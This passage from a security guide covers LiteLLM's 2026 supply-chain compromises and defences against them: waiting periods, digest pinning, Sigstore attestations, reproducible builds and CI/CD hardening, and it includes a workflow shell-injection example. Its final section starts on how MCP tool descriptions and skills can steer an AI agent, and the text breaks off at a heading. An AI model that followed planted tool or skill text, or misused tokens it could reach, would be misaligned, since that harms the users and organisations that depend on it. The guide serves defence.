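LiteLLM users faced both risks within a week in October 2026. On 14 October, *Security flaws found in top open source AI gateway* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that users should patch immediately. *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft* (Woollacott, 2026) repeated the advice the next day. The malicious release followed on 21 October.

A company that applied a seven-day wait to everything would have avoided the malware but left the flaws open for a week. Switching its server to `latest` would have closed them, but a restart on the morning of the attack could then have installed the malware. The best response was to install one fixed version by its digest and keep the wait for everything else.

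Exceptions need to be that narrow because a fix can bring other new packages with it. In pip, setting the wait to zero removes it for every package in the command, including dependencies. In uv, `exclude-newer-package` changes the limit for a single package. In the March attack on Axios, a popular JavaScript library, the malicious versions included a newly published dependency that carried the malware, according to Willison. A rule that exempted only Axios would still have blocked that dependency.

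The veterinary company could use this rule:

1. A release may skip the wait if an advisory from the project or a public vulnerability database lists the company's version as affected and the new one as fixed. The flaw must also be under attack or open to someone without an administrator's key.
2. If the company can close the flaw another way, such as by switching off a feature or blocking outside access, it does that first and keeps the normal wait.
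3. Otherwise, the owner of the approval reads the changes and installs the fixed release by digest within 24 hours.
4. Any dependency that is new or has changed still has to be at least three days old, unless the fix requires it.

For a container image, meeting the fourth condition means comparing the package lists of the old and new images. The company should also choose the fixed release closest to its current one, since there will be fewer changes to read.

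A harder case would arise if an advisory on 27 October described a flaw that lets outsiders into the gateway without a key, and the fix came out the same day. Attackers might start exploiting the flaw within 36 hours, but the fix would come from a project whose pipeline had published malware six days earlier. Jensen and Wang wrote on 23 October that they were confident they could safely issue a release that day, but a customer has little means of checking this.

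A company that doesn't receive LiteLLM's private early fixes may also have less than 36 hours. On 27 October, Jensen, Dholakia and Jaffer (2026) warned in *Introducing the LiteLLM Private Registry* that AI agents help attackers turn a public patch into an attack before users upgrade.

The veterinary company can gain time because only its own 12 developers use the gateway. It can block all access from the internet within minutes and require developers to connect through the company's private network. An attacker would then need to control a laptop or an agent first. The owner can then read the changes, run the new image overnight with decoy credentials and install it the next day if nothing looks wrong. If a gateway has to stay open to the public, its owner has to either install the fix after a quick review or shut the gateway down until someone can review it properly. For a gateway that holds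 several providers' keys, a day's outage usually does less harm than installing a compromised fix.

### If everyone waits

Critics object that waiting works only because other people install first. If everyone waited three days, malware might go unnoticed until then and reach everyone at once. The objection is partly right. Users discovered the March malware because it crashed their machines, and with fewer early users, they would probably have found it later.

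But malicious releases can sometimes be found before they harm anyone. PyPI works with security researchers who regularly scan packages, including new files that nobody else has installed, and reports from a group of trusted researchers triggered an automatic quarantine of the malicious telnyx release. Universal waiting is also a long way off, since fewer than one in ten projects in the Dependabot study had adopted a waiting period. A company that wants to help find malicious releases can test new versions during the wait on a machine with decoy credentials and report what it finds.

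A stronger objection is that patient attackers can evade a waiting period. Malware can stay inactive for a week, or hide well enough that no scanner flags it. The backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool used on most Linux systems, went unnoticed for about five weeks in 2024. A 2020 study cited by He and colleagues found that malicious packages remained available for 209 days on average, which is longer than any practical waiting period.

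In Willison's summary, William Woodruff claims only that waiting stops most of the high-profile attacks that try to reach many users quickly. Such attacks are common and the setting is free, so the waiting period is justified. For slower attacks, the company has to rely on the firewall and the spending caps from its conditions of approval.

### Keeping pins up to date

Pins also become dangerous with age. After the October attack, EconoTimes' *SlowMist Warns LiteLLM 1.107.0 May Expose Cloud and AI Credentials* (2026) passed on a security company's advice to pin LiteLLM to version 1.106.2, and *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* told affected users to reinstall that version. This was sensible advice against the malware, but on 6 December OffSeq's *Threat Radar* (2026) listed a critical flaw, present in version 1.106.2, that lets someone read files through the gateway without logging in.

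A company that pinned that version on 21 October and didn't check it again would have been running a gateway with a publicly known vulnerability 46 days later. The 90-day limit in the veterinary company's decision record would not have helped in time. The owner also needs an automatic daily check that compares the stored package list with new advisories and sends an alert when it finds a match.

LiteLLM announced several weeks of security releases after the security company Trail of Bits reviewed its code, so more fixes are likely. A company that treats each release as an emergency will soon stop reading the changes, so it helps that LiteLLM also fixes older release lines. For example, a company on version 1.106.2 can fix the December flaw by installing 1.106.5, without taking on the new features of later versions.

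## Checking that a published package matches its source

Pinning a digest ensures that the veterinary company installs the same file every time, but it doesn't show where the file came from. The developer read parts of LiteLLM's code on GitHub and still has to check whether the downloaded package contains that code. The developer can do this in three ways, each of which requires something different from the supplier.

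| Method | Inputs | Output | What it cannot detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the files | The package and the commit it should come from | A list of differences | Malicious code in the commit itself; changes inside compiled files |
| Verify an attestation | The package, its attestation and a policy | Accept or reject | A malicious release from the approved workflow |
| Rebuild the package | The commit, the build instructions and the same tools | Matching or different digests | Malicious code in the commit; a compromised tool that both builds use |

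### Comparing a package with its commit

The developer unpacks the package without installing it. A wheel, the ready-to-install format for Python packages, is a zip archive. With a copy of LiteLLM's repository in a folder called `source`, the comparison takes four commands:

```
pip download --no-deps --only-binary=:all: litellm==1.106.5
unzip litellm-1.106.5-*.whl -d package
git -C source checkout <full commit hash>
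diff -r package source
```

The `--only-binary` option stops pip from downloading a source archive, because that download could run the project's build code. The last command lists every file that differs or exists on only one side. Files found only in the repository are usually tests and documentation, but any file found only in the package needs an explanation.

Even a clean release rarely matches its public source exactly. Singh compared every file in the source archive of LiteLLM's malicious October release with the project's public history. The official tag pointed to a commit from 06:59 UTC whose settings gave the version as 1.108.0, not 1.107.0. The archive was closer to a commit from 08:50, but five of its files had been edited. Four of the edits, which also appeared in two clean LiteLLM releases, each added a harmless line about a README file. The fifth added `data = "cook"` to the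 build settings, which told the build tool to copy a folder named `cook` into the package.

A reviewer who required an exact match would have rejected the clean releases too. It is more practical to keep a short list of the differences that a project's build normally produces and read every other difference. With the four README edits on that list, the reviewer would have had one line to read in the October archive.

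That line was the only trace of the attack in the source archive, which left out the `cook` folder. The wheels contained the malware, in three files of 12, 22,252 and 25,509 bytes. These files were outside the `litellm` folder, so comparing that folder alone would have found nothing. The developer should therefore compare the full contents of the file that the company will install.

To check a container image, the developer exports its files without starting it, then compares LiteLLM's own files with the commit and the other 150 packages with their published wheels. An image and a PyPI package with the same version number may come from different commits. After the March attack, LiteLLM published the results of comparing 20 PyPI releases and 20 images with their commits. The results list different commits for the package and the image of version 1.81.15.

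File comparison also has two limits. LiteLLM compiles part of its package from Rust code, and the repository has no copy of the compiled files to compare. Comparison also misses malicious code that is in the repository itself. In the XZ Utils attack, it would have exposed the script that activated the backdoor, because that script was only in the release archives. But it would have missed the malicious code itself, which the attacker had hidden in the public repository, disguised as test files.

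### Signing without a stored key

An attestation lets the user check a file's origin without downloading the source. Earlier signatures, such as those made with PGP, depended on personal keys, and users had to find out who owned each key. In 2023 PyPI examined the 1,069 keys behind its recent PGP signatures. It could meaningfully verify only 36% of the keys and stopped accepting PGP signatures.

Sigstore, an open-source signing system, ties a signature to a build workflow instead of a person's key. On GitHub, it works as follows:

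1. The workflow asks GitHub for an identity token. GitHub signs the token, which contains the names of the repository and workflow, the branch or tag, and the commit on which the workflow is running.
2. The workflow creates a new pair of keys. It sends the public key and the token to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority.
3. Fulcio checks GitHub's signature and issues a certificate that links the public key to the details in the token. The certificate expires after ten minutes.
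4. The workflow computes the package's digest, puts it in a statement with the file's name, and signs the statement with the private key.
5. The workflow records the signature and certificate in Rekor, a public log in which nobody can alter old entries without detection. It then discards the private key.

The user's verification program computes the digest of the downloaded file and compares it with the one in the statement. It checks the signature against the certificate and confirms that Fulcio issued the certificate. It also checks that the log contains the entry and that the signing took place within the certificate's ten-minute validity period.

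Anyone with a GitHub account can build malware in their own repository and get a valid certificate containing that repository's name, and the resulting file will pass all these checks. The signature is useful only if the program also compares the certificate with a policy that specifies the expected repository, workflow and commit.

### PyPI attestations and the release repository

PyPI has accepted attestations under the PEP 740 standard since November 2024. It takes them only from a project's registered trusted publisher and verifies them at upload. In the simplest kind, a publish attestation, the statement contains only the file's name and digest, so all the information about the file's origin is in the certificate.

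The certificate describes the repository where the workflow ran. In most projects, that repository also contains the code, but LiteLLM changed this after the March attack. Dholakia explains in *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM* that the company put testing and release in separate repositories to make the release credentials harder to reach. The release workflow fetches the code from elsewhere, and GitHub's token doesn't record where. A certificate from this workflow would therefore identify the release repository and one of its commits, but not the commit that contains LiteLLM's code.

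This separation protects the credentials but makes the attestation less informative. The workflow could add the code's origin to the signed statement, but anyone able to edit the workflow could falsify that entry. It would be more reliable to build and attest the package in the code repository and use the release repository only for publishing. The certificate would then contain the code repository's name and commit.

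### Container signatures with cosign

Cosign, Sigstore's tool for signing container images, can use either a stored key or a short-lived certificate. A stored-key signature contains no verified information about the repository, workflow or commit.

LiteLLM began signing its images with a stored key after the March attack. It advised users to fetch the matching public key from a fixed commit, because people can move a release tag unless rules prevent it. In October, the attacker had the power to change such rules.

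LiteLLM replaced the signing key on 23 October. According to LiteLLM, a week later GitHub showed the commit with the new key as verified, and the company published the key's fingerprint (a short value for checking that a key is genuine). Until then, customers had little independent evidence that the new key was genuine, and an attacker had just controlled the repositories of the organisation that supplied it.

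In November, LiteLLM switched to short-lived certificates, starting with version 1.111.0-dev.3. LiteLLM's *Docker Image Security Guide* also shows a certificate check for 1.108.15, a release from an older line. Images from before 21 October still need the old key. If one check fails, the user should look up which method applies to that release before rejecting the image or ignoring the failure.

### SLSA levels

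SLSA is a framework for describing how well a project protects its source and builds. Version 1.2, from November 2025, has separate levels for each.

| Level | Main requirement |
|---|---|
| Build 1 | The project publishes provenance, which may be unsigned |
| Build 2 | A hosted build service creates and signs the provenance |
| Build 3 | The service also isolates builds from one another and keeps signing secrets away from the build steps |
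| Source 1 | The project keeps its code under version control |
| Source 2 | The system preserves the history of changes and issues provenance for each revision |
| Source 3 | The system continuously enforces the project's technical rules for protected branches |
| Source 4 | Two trusted people review every change to those branches |

A high build level makes it harder to forge provenance or tamper with a build, but it does not make the source trustworthy. A service that meets Build 3 would build an attacker's repository just as securely as LiteLLM's. A source level applies to revisions of one repository, so a high level for LiteLLM's repository is irrelevant if the package came from somewhere else.

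### A policy for the gateway

The veterinary company could use the following policy for new LiteLLM images with short-lived certificates:

1. The signature covers the exact digest that the company will put in its configuration.
2. The certificate is from Sigstore, the identity in it is from GitHub, and the public log contains the signature.
3. The repository in the certificate is LiteLLM's release repository, letter for letter, and the workflow is the normal release workflow on the main branch.
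4. The owner of the approval has reviewed the release repository's commit. If that commit is new, the owner reads what changed, especially the line that determines where the code comes from.
5. LiteLLM's files in the image match a specific commit on the main branch or a maintained release branch of `BerriAI/litellm`, apart from the differences on the company's list.
6. If a signature is missing or any check fails, the company keeps running its current image until someone finds the reason.

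Cosign can check the first four conditions, once the owner has approved a commit:

```
cosign verify \
  --certificate-oidc-issuer <GitHub's token service> \
  --certificate-identity <release workflow, repository and branch> \
  --certificate-github-workflow-sha <approved commit> \
  ghcr.io/berriai/litellm@sha256:<digest of the image>
```

Cosign also accepts a pattern in place of an exact identity. If the pattern matches any repository with "litellm" in its name, an attacker's signature could pass the check, because anyone can create such a repository.

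The fourth condition requires access to the release repository. If customers can't read it, the owner should ask LiteLLM to explain each new commit and rely more on the fifth condition.

### Rebuilding from source

To rebuild a package, the developer takes the source commit, installs the same versions of the build tools on a clean machine, runs the published build instructions and computes the digest of the result. If this digest matches the published file's, the official build system added nothing to what that source and those tools produce. Unlike a file comparison, rebuilding also checks compiled code.

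Different digests are harder to interpret, because the same source can produce them if a build records the current time, stores files in a different order or includes the name of a temporary folder. Researchers call a build reproducible if repeating it from the same source with the same tools always gives identical files.

Reproducibility varies widely between software ecosystems. Benedetti, Solarin and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study on Reproducible Packaging in Open-Source Ecosystems*, tested 4,000 packages from each of six ecosystems. All the npm packages were reproducible, but only 12.2% of the Python packages were. Most of the failures came from the packaging tools, and changing those tools and their settings made nearly all the packages reproducible.

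Reproducing a file that somebody else has published is harder, because the original tools and settings may be unknown. In *Investigating the Reproducibility of NPM Packages*, Goswami, Gupta and colleagues (2020) rebuilt 3,390 versions of 226 popular npm packages and matched 2,087 of them, or about 62%. Match rates are higher for Nix, a package system that records every build tool and dependency. In *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?*, Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2025) rebuilt 709,816 Nix packages from 2017 to 2023. The share that matched exactly ranged from 69% to 91% and rose over time.

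A company with one part-time reviewer shouldn't try to rebuild 150 packages itself, but it can use other people's results. Google's OSS Rebuild, which began in 2025, rebuilds packages from PyPI, npm and the Rust registry and publishes signed attestations of the results. It ignores some harmless differences, such as how an archive compresses its files, so its matches are slightly weaker evidence than identical digests.

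### The March files

Comparing the two malicious March releases with the public source would have exposed both. In each, the proxy file contained code that was not in the repository, and version 1.82.8 also added a start-up file, `litellm_init.pth`. Rebuilding from clean source would have produced different digests too, but the mismatch would have been a useful warning only if LiteLLM's normal releases were reproducible.

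Checking for PyPI attestations would not have helped identify the malicious LiteLLM releases, because the genuine ones could not have had attestations either. LiteLLM published from CircleCI at the time, and PyPI lists only GitHub, GitLab, Google Cloud Build and ActiveState as supporting trusted publishing. A policy requiring attestations would have rejected every LiteLLM release.

The same attack would be easier to notice in a project that normally publishes attestations. In December 2024, attackers published four malicious versions of Ultralytics, a popular computer-vision library. The first two came through the project's own workflow and had valid attestations. The other two, uploaded with a stolen token, had none, so a user who expected an attestation could have rejected them. The attestations on the first two led investigators to a commit without any malicious code, which showed that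 the attackers had interfered with the build.

### What the October signatures recorded

The attacker's change in October pointed LiteLLM's release repository to `Berri-AI/litellm`, according to Cornelißen. The official name, `BerriAI/litellm`, has no hyphen.

LiteLLM was still signing its container images with a stored key, so each signature linked the malicious image's digest to the official key and contained no verified information about its source. A user who followed LiteLLM's instructions that morning would have seen a successful check. No policy based on those signatures could have distinguished the malicious image from a genuine one.

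The evidence for the PyPI files is less direct. Cornelißen writes that their signature and origin looked correct because the real pipeline had produced them, but does not show an attestation's contents. Jensen and Wang's account of the attack is enough to infer what a standard attestation would have contained. The workflow ran in LiteLLM's release repository, so GitHub's token would have identified that repository, its usual workflow and the commit with the attacker's change. The certificate would not have contained the name `Berri-AI/litellm`.

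This inference assumes that the workflow attached attestations to its uploads, which trusted publishing allows but does not require. The certificates would settle the question. Any that exist are still in Sigstore's public log, because deleting a package from PyPI does not delete its log entries.

If the inference is right, the result depends on how strict the user's policy was:

| Policy for the October PyPI files | Likely result |
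|---|---|
| Any valid attestation | Accept |
| LiteLLM's release repository and workflow | Accept |
| `BerriAI/litellm` as the repository in the certificate | Reject, along with every genuine release from the separate release repository |
| The release repository at a commit the user has reviewed | Reject until someone approves the new commit |

Only the last policy would have stopped the malicious files while accepting normal releases, and only if the reviewer noticed an added hyphen in a repository name. A program that compares the name with the expected one is more dependable than a person reading the change.

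Comparing the published files with the source repository would have caught both the malicious packages and the malicious images. No public commit in LiteLLM's official repository contains the `cook` folder, and *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* reports the same three extra files in the images. A reviewer could have rejected the release because of these unexplained files, without understanding the encoded malware.

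Rebuilding from the official code could not have produced the three files, but rebuilding from the attacker's repository with the same tools could have matched the malicious package exactly. The official tag would also have caused confusion, because its settings would have produced a package labelled 1.108.0. The user therefore has to choose the repository and commit independently of the release under review.

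### How many packages have attestations

PyPI's review of 2025 reported that 17% of that year's uploads included an attestation. If the 150 Python packages in the veterinary company's gateway were typical, about 26 would have one. The real number could be higher, since popular projects are more likely to use automated publishing. But a rule requiring attestations for every package would still block most updates.

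The npm figures are older. GitHub, which owns npm, counted more than 3,800 projects with provenance in autumn 2023, when the registry held over two million packages. The number has probably grown considerably, because in July 2025 npm began creating provenance automatically for public projects that use trusted publishing.

At the end of 2025, none of the three main installers, pip, uv and npm, verified attestations by default during installation. The command `npm audit signatures` checks packages that are already installed, so a malicious installation script may already have run. Pnpm, an alternative installer for npm packages, could be set to refuse a new version if its evidence of origin was weaker than that of earlier versions.

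The veterinary company can apply the same rule to its Python packages. A short program records which of the 150 packages have attestations, and from which repository and workflow. At each update, it stops if an attestation disappears or its repository or workflow changes. The developer looks into those cases and compares files by hand only for LiteLLM itself. That comparison should take a few minutes per release once the list of normal differences exists.

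## Hardening the build pipeline

File comparison and attestations help customers only once a release exists, but the supplier can stop a malicious release earlier, in the build pipeline. LiteLLM's pipeline leaked the publishing token in March and published the attacker's code in October. The veterinary company has its own pipeline, which downloads the approved gateway image, tests it and installs it on the server. The company can secure its own pipeline but can only question LiteLLM about LiteLLM's.

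Each stage of a release puts some credential or power within an attacker's reach:

| Stage | What is within reach | How an attacker can steal or misuse it | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The power to start a workflow | An outsider's proposed change runs with the project's secrets | No secrets for outsiders' code; release secrets only for protected branches |
| Dependency fetch | Tokens for private packages | A compromised package runs during installation | Fixed digests, a waiting period, no other secrets in the job |
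| Test and scan | Test keys, and sometimes every secret in the pipeline | A scanner reads the environment variables | A separate environment; test keys with low spending caps |
| Build | The file that customers will install | A build tool adds code to it | A clean machine for each build; fixed tools |
| Sign | A signing key, or the right to request a certificate | The pipeline signs the attacker's file | Signing in its own job, with a short-lived certificate |
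| Approve | An approver's account | A thief approves the release, or switches the rule off | Approval on a physical device; separate control of the rules |
| Publish | A registry credential | A thief copies it and uploads from elsewhere | Trusted publishing |

### Events that let outsiders run code

Anyone can open a pull request (a proposed change) on a public GitHub project. With the ordinary `pull_request` trigger, GitHub tests an outsider's code without giving it the project's secrets. A workflow started by the `pull_request_target` trigger runs with the project's own permissions so that it can label or answer the request. If that workflow downloads and runs the proposed code, the outsider can read the secrets. PyPI advises projects to avoid this trigger because it is difficult to use securely.

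Outsiders can also attack through text, such as the title of a pull request:

```
# Unsafe: GitHub pastes the title into the command
run: echo "Checking ${{ github.event.pull_request.title }}"

# Safer: the shell receives the title as data
env:
  TITLE: ${{ github.event.pull_request.title }}
run: echo "Checking $TITLE"
```

In the unsafe version, a title containing a quotation mark and a command can make the shell run that command.

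Someone with write access can more simply push a new branch containing an edited workflow file, which GitHub then runs with the repository's secrets. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) reports that the October attacker did this in two LiteLLM repositories between 22:11 and 22:12 UTC on 10 October. The workflows sent the secrets to an address on webhook.site, a public service for receiving web requests, and the attacker deleted the records of both runs minutes later.

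After the March attack, Dholakia and Jaff reported removing about 6,000 open branches to make this kind of abuse harder. Deleting old branches removes any unsafe workflows in them, but it can't stop someone with write access from creating a new branch. A GitHub environment is a better control because it restricts a named group of secrets to chosen branches and can require a reviewer's approval.

Some releases also come from unmerged code. Dholakia and Jaffer explain in *April Townhall Updates* that LiteLLM's "dev" releases come from a pull request written for one customer's situation. The review that protects the main branch may not cover such a release, so customers should ask what checks apply to it.

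### Scanners and tests without publishing secrets

A scanner needs to read the code but not publish it. Isolating LiteLLM's scanner, removing the stored credentials or pinning the scanner's version would each probably have prevented the March theft. Isolation is the most reliable of the three because it works even if the pinned version turns out to be malicious.

Some tests need secrets to run. In April, LiteLLM began requiring changes to pass tests of model providers' APIs before they could reach the main branch, and such tests normally need provider keys. Those keys should have low spending caps and be used for nothing else.

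On GitHub, a project can give each job different permissions:

```
permissions: {}              # nothing by default
jobs:
  test:
    permissions:
      contents: read         # may read the code
  build:
    permissions:
      contents: read
  publish:
    needs: [test, build]
    environment: release     # can require a reviewer
    permissions:
      id-token: write        # may request a publishing credential
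```

In this pipeline, tests and builds run on separate machines, so a malicious test tool can't alter the finished package. The publish job receives that package, checks its digest and uploads it. It should not install other packages or run the project's code, since any code running in that job could also request a publishing credential.

### Fixing build actions to commits

A GitHub action is a build step that a workflow fetches from another repository. Most workflows could refer to it by either a version tag or a commit hash. According to Boost Security, the Trivy attackers used a service account on 19 March to make 75 of the 76 tags of Trivy's action point to malicious code. Workflows that used one of those tags, even for an old version, would have fetched the malicious code on their next run, while workflows that used an earlier commit hash would have kept the code they had.

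This command lists the actions that a project names by tag or branch:

```
grep -rnE 'uses: *[^ ]+@' .github/workflows | grep -vE '@[0-9a-f]{40}'
```

The reviewer should also confirm that each commit belongs to the action's own repository, because GitHub can serve a commit from someone else's fork under the original repository's name. Zizmor, a tool that PyPI recommends and LiteLLM adopted after March, checks for unpinned actions and other unsafe settings.

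An action fixed to one version can still download the latest version of another program, and many pipelines install tools without using actions. Accounts of the March theft differ on whether an action was involved. Snyk writes that the compromised action took LiteLLM's token from a GitHub machine, but also that the pipeline installed Trivy through apt, a Linux package installer, without a fixed version. LiteLLM says that the pipeline ran on CircleCI. LiteLLM is in a better position to know, and the detail about apt fits its account.

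If LiteLLM is right, pinning GitHub actions to specific commits would not have prevented the theft, because the scanner came in through LiteLLM's CircleCI dependencies. Three days after the attack, LiteLLM had pinned all its GitHub actions but was still working on those dependencies. A supplier's assurance that it pins its actions therefore covers only part of its build pipeline.

### How trusted publishing replaces a stored token

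Trusted publishing removes the credential that the March attackers stole. On PyPI, it works in four steps:

1. The project registers the repository and workflow that may publish, and can add a GitHub environment as a further condition.
2. When the publish job runs, it sends PyPI the same kind of GitHub identity token that Sigstore uses.
3. PyPI compares the details in the token with the registration.
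4. If they match, PyPI issues an upload credential that expires within minutes.

The project has to revoke its old PyPI tokens as well, because registering a workflow does not disable them.

With trusted publishing, PyPI can verify which workflow is publishing a package, but not whether the person who started it was authorized to do so. The ability to publish therefore depends on controlling the repository rather than holding a token. That was already a danger for LiteLLM in March, when the attackers also controlled a GitHub account with broad permissions in the project. Trusted publishing would have closed their easiest route, but they might still have been able to publish through the official workflow.

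### LiteLLM's "CI/CD v2"

LiteLLM stopped releases for a week after the March attack and announced its new pipeline, "CI/CD v2", on 30 March. The release notes for *v1.83.0*, the first version it published afterwards, describe a pipeline rebuilt from scratch with isolated environments and short-lived credentials. On 10 April, Dholakia and Jaffer wrote that the company had "begun moving" to isolated environments, and that the changes were in the current release workflow. Both statements can be true if LiteLLM converted the release workflow first, but a customer who read only the release notes would have thought the work was finished.

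| | Before the March attack | After the redesign | On 21 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and scans | Same environment as the publishing credentials | Isolated environments | Played no known part |
| Release workflow | Same pipeline as the tests | Separate release repository | Attacker changes where it fetches the code |
| PyPI credential | Stored token | Trusted publishing | Pipeline publishes the attacker's package |
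| Container images | Unsigned | Signed; fixed release tags on Docker Hub | Pipeline signs the malicious images under a new tag |
| Approval | None needed with the stolen token | An engineer starts a release and a device-locked account approves it | Any two engineers |

The redesign addresses the March attack well, because a compromised scanner in an isolated environment would have found no PyPI token to steal. The fixed release tags that Dholakia announced also prevent anyone from replacing an existing Docker Hub image, but they would not have stopped an attacker who published a new version.

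LiteLLM gave four aims for the new pipeline: limit what each package can access, keep fewer secrets in environment variables, avoid compromised packages, and prevent tampering with releases. These are sensible lessons from an attack that came through a package, but none directly concerns who can administer the GitHub organisation, and in October the attacker had an administrator's token.

### What an owner's token could override

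The restriction on merging at first blocked the attacker's proposal. The attacker then overrode the branch protection and changed the source, between 10:08 and 11:08 UTC on 21 October according to The Hacker News.

Jensen and Wang are right that the attacker could also have used an owner's token to remove the approval rule that LiteLLM relaxed that week. Keeping the rule would have forced the attacker to make one more conspicuous change. But nobody stopped the release after the first one, so a second might not have helped.

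The relaxed rule also gave less protection than "any two engineers" suggests, because the owner's token had already led the attacker to both engineers' tokens. Jensen and Wang's later account shows that the controls were not independent, since one token was enough to get past all of them. On the day of the attack, LiteLLM had written that the attacker needed to defeat "multiple independent security controls".

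A short calculation shows why adding approvers would not have fixed this. Let *a* be the number of credentials a thief must steal to publish under the current rules, and *c* the number needed to loosen the rules and then publish. The thief can take the easier route, so the real protection is

min(*a*, *c*).

LiteLLM's normal rule required two accounts for a release, but the owner's token could both change that rule and start a release. One credential was therefore enough, and it would still have been enough if the rule had required ten approvers. If one credential can be used to obtain another, the two also have to be counted as one.

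No single credential should be able both to change the release rules and to publish. This is hard to enforce entirely within GitHub, because an organisation's owner can usually grant their own account any missing permission. At least one of the two powers has to be held somewhere the owner does not control.

### Separating the two powers

The easiest improvement is a separate administrator account. The owner uses an ordinary account for daily work and signs in to the administrator account only to change settings, and no program stores a token for it. If LiteLLM had done this, the token in its Agent Platform could not have switched off the branch protection. The agents needed even less access than a normal developer, since their job was to propose changes. A token limited to that job would not have allowed most of what followed.

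A separate account makes the powerful credential harder to steal, but whoever steals it can still do everything. To separate the powers fully, a supplier can publish from a second system with different administrators. For example, PyPI accepts trusted publishing from Google Cloud Build and GitLab as well as GitHub. The publishing system would keep its own approval rule and its own record of the approved source repository, so the GitHub owner could change the code but not the conditions for releasing it. Reviewers would still have to catch malicious code in the official repository.

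Hardware-bound approval requires someone to use a physical device that holds a secret nobody can copy off it. Each release needs this approval, because a device that protects only the login does not help once a thief has a token issued after that login, as happened in October. The owner of the GitHub organisation must also be unable to remove the requirement. One way to ensure this is for the device to sign each release's digest and for customers to refuse any release without that signature, even though an attacker could still publish one. Because the signature alone proves only that someone used the device, the approver needs to see the source repository and commit before signing.

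A 24-hour delay on loosening a rule gives people time to notice a theft. Tightening a rule can still take effect immediately. In October, 91 minutes passed between the start of the override and the release on PyPI. With a delay, the attacker would have had to wait until 10:08 UTC the next day, and LiteLLM's staff would have had a full working day to reverse the change. GitHub applies a new setting at once, so the separate publishing system has to enforce the delay by refusing to publish for 24 hours after anyone loosens the rules or changes the release workflow. Routine releases and urgent security fixes under the existing rules would not have to wait.

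A delay is useless unless somebody hears about the change. The October attacker gave LiteLLM several chances to notice:

| Time (UTC) | Event that could trigger an alert | Time before or after the PyPI release |
|---|---|---|
| 10 October, 22:11 | New workflows on new branches read the repository's secrets | More than ten days before |
| Minutes later | Someone deletes the records of those runs | More than ten days before |
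| 21 October, from 10:08 | Someone overrides the branch protection | Up to 91 minutes before |
| 21 October, 11:53 | Someone deletes the release's run records | 14 minutes after |
| 21 October, 12:06 | An Upwind researcher reports the attack | 27 minutes after |

The override began at 3:08 a.m. in California, so an email would probably have gone unread. The alert should ring a phone, and the GitHub owner's account should not be able to turn it off. Outside reports should trigger the same kind of alert, because LiteLLM learned of the malicious release nearly an hour after Upwind reported it.

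### The cost to a small team

A team of three could probably set up separate administrator accounts and basic alerts in an afternoon. Each person needs two hardware keys, in case one is lost. A second publishing system might take several days to build and needs its own updates and reviews afterwards.

Approval by a second person takes more effort over time, because someone always has to be available. LiteLLM's relaxed rule illustrates a predictable problem. A rule that works for a weekly release may be too slow for several urgent ones, and a busy team will switch it off. The team should practise an urgent release under the normal rule and add a second approval device or another approver if the release takes too long. Hardening can also create work elsewhere. After the redesign, LiteLLM had to prepare its release notes by hand for a time.

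A project with one maintainer can't require a second approver, but it can delay rule changes by a day and alert the maintainer to them. If a thief loosens a rule, the maintainer then has time to cancel the change. Volunteers who maintain a small library may reasonably refuse even this much work. A company that depends on the library can pay for the work, or move the library into a process without access to the company's keys.

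### The veterinary company's own pipeline

Malware in a gateway package can steal secrets from a customer's build pipeline before the gateway goes into service. Snyk notes that the start-up file in the second March release of LiteLLM could run during build steps. A company that installed that release only for a test could have exposed every secret available to the test.

The veterinary company needs two pipeline jobs. The first downloads the approved image by its digest, checks the signature and starts the gateway with decoy credentials. This job has no access to the company's server. The second holds the key for installing software on that server, but never runs the image or installs a package. It sends the server the approved digest, and the server fetches the image itself. Neither job needs the real provider keys, which stay on the server.

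If the company keeps its settings and workflows on GitHub, its owner account needs the same protection as LiteLLM's. Suppose the developer who approves gateway updates also owns the GitHub organisation and has an owner's token on their laptop. The coding agent on that laptop could read the token, and so could any malicious package the agent installs. Anyone who obtained the token could change the approved digest and run the installation job. The owner account should therefore be separate here too, and the server should accept only digests that the approver has signed with a hardware key.

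### Questions for a supplier

The customer can answer some questions about a supplier's pipeline by reading its public workflow files. Others require internal records, which the supplier can share with names and secrets removed. A written promise is weaker evidence than a record, but the customer can check it after the next incident.

| Question | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|
| Which credentials can publish a release, and do any old tokens still work? | The registry's list of publishers and tokens, with dates of revocation |
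| Can a test or scanner obtain a publishing credential? | The permissions of each job in the workflow files |
| Do all third-party build tools have fixed digests, including those that are not GitHub actions? | The workflow and installation scripts, plus a Zizmor report |
| Can an outsider's pull request run code with secrets? | The triggers in the workflow files |
| Can you publish code that nobody has merged? | The release workflow's source settings, and the approval record for one such release |
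| Who can change the release rules, and can the same account publish? | A list of roles, and a test in which an owner tries to publish alone and fails |
| When did you last loosen a release rule? | An extract from the audit log, with the reason and the date the old rule returned |
| Who responds if a rule changes at three in the morning? | The result of a drill, with the time from change to response |
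| Which agents and other programs hold tokens for your repositories? | A list with each token's permissions, owner and expiry date |
| How do you confirm that an exposed credential no longer works? | A record of a failed login with the old credential |

A LiteLLM customer can start with *What we are changing after October 21*, which the company published on 30 October. The post covers both completed changes and commitments, so the customer should ask for a completion date for each commitment and check again on that date.

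A security audit doesn't prove that a vendor has revoked an exposed key. On 8 September, LiteLLM announced an updated SOC 2 Type 2 report, in which an auditor assesses whether a company's controls worked over a past period. The master key exposed in May still worked that day. This doesn't show that the auditor made a mistake, because the audit may have covered an earlier period or left out the experimental Agent Platform. A customer should ask which systems and dates the report covers, and still ask to see a login attempt with the exposed key fail.

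## Vetting plugins, MCP servers and skills

A supplier with a well-protected pipeline can still publish a plugin that makes an AI agent misbehave, because part of a plugin is text that the model reads. The model uses an MCP server's tool descriptions to choose a tool and decide what data to send, so changing one sentence in a description can alter the agent's behaviour as much as changing a line of code.

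Skills depend on text even more. A skill is a folder of written instructions, and sometimes scripts, for one kind of task, such as preparing release notes. The agent loads the folder when a task requires it and follows the instructions with the permissions it already has.

A company can pin a skill or a local MCP server to a digest, as with any package. But a remote MCP server runs on its operator's machines, so the operator can change its code or descriptions without publishing a new version. The US National Security Agency (NSA) warns in *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) that a server users have already approved can often gain new capabilities or reach more data without new approval.

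### How a description can mislead a model

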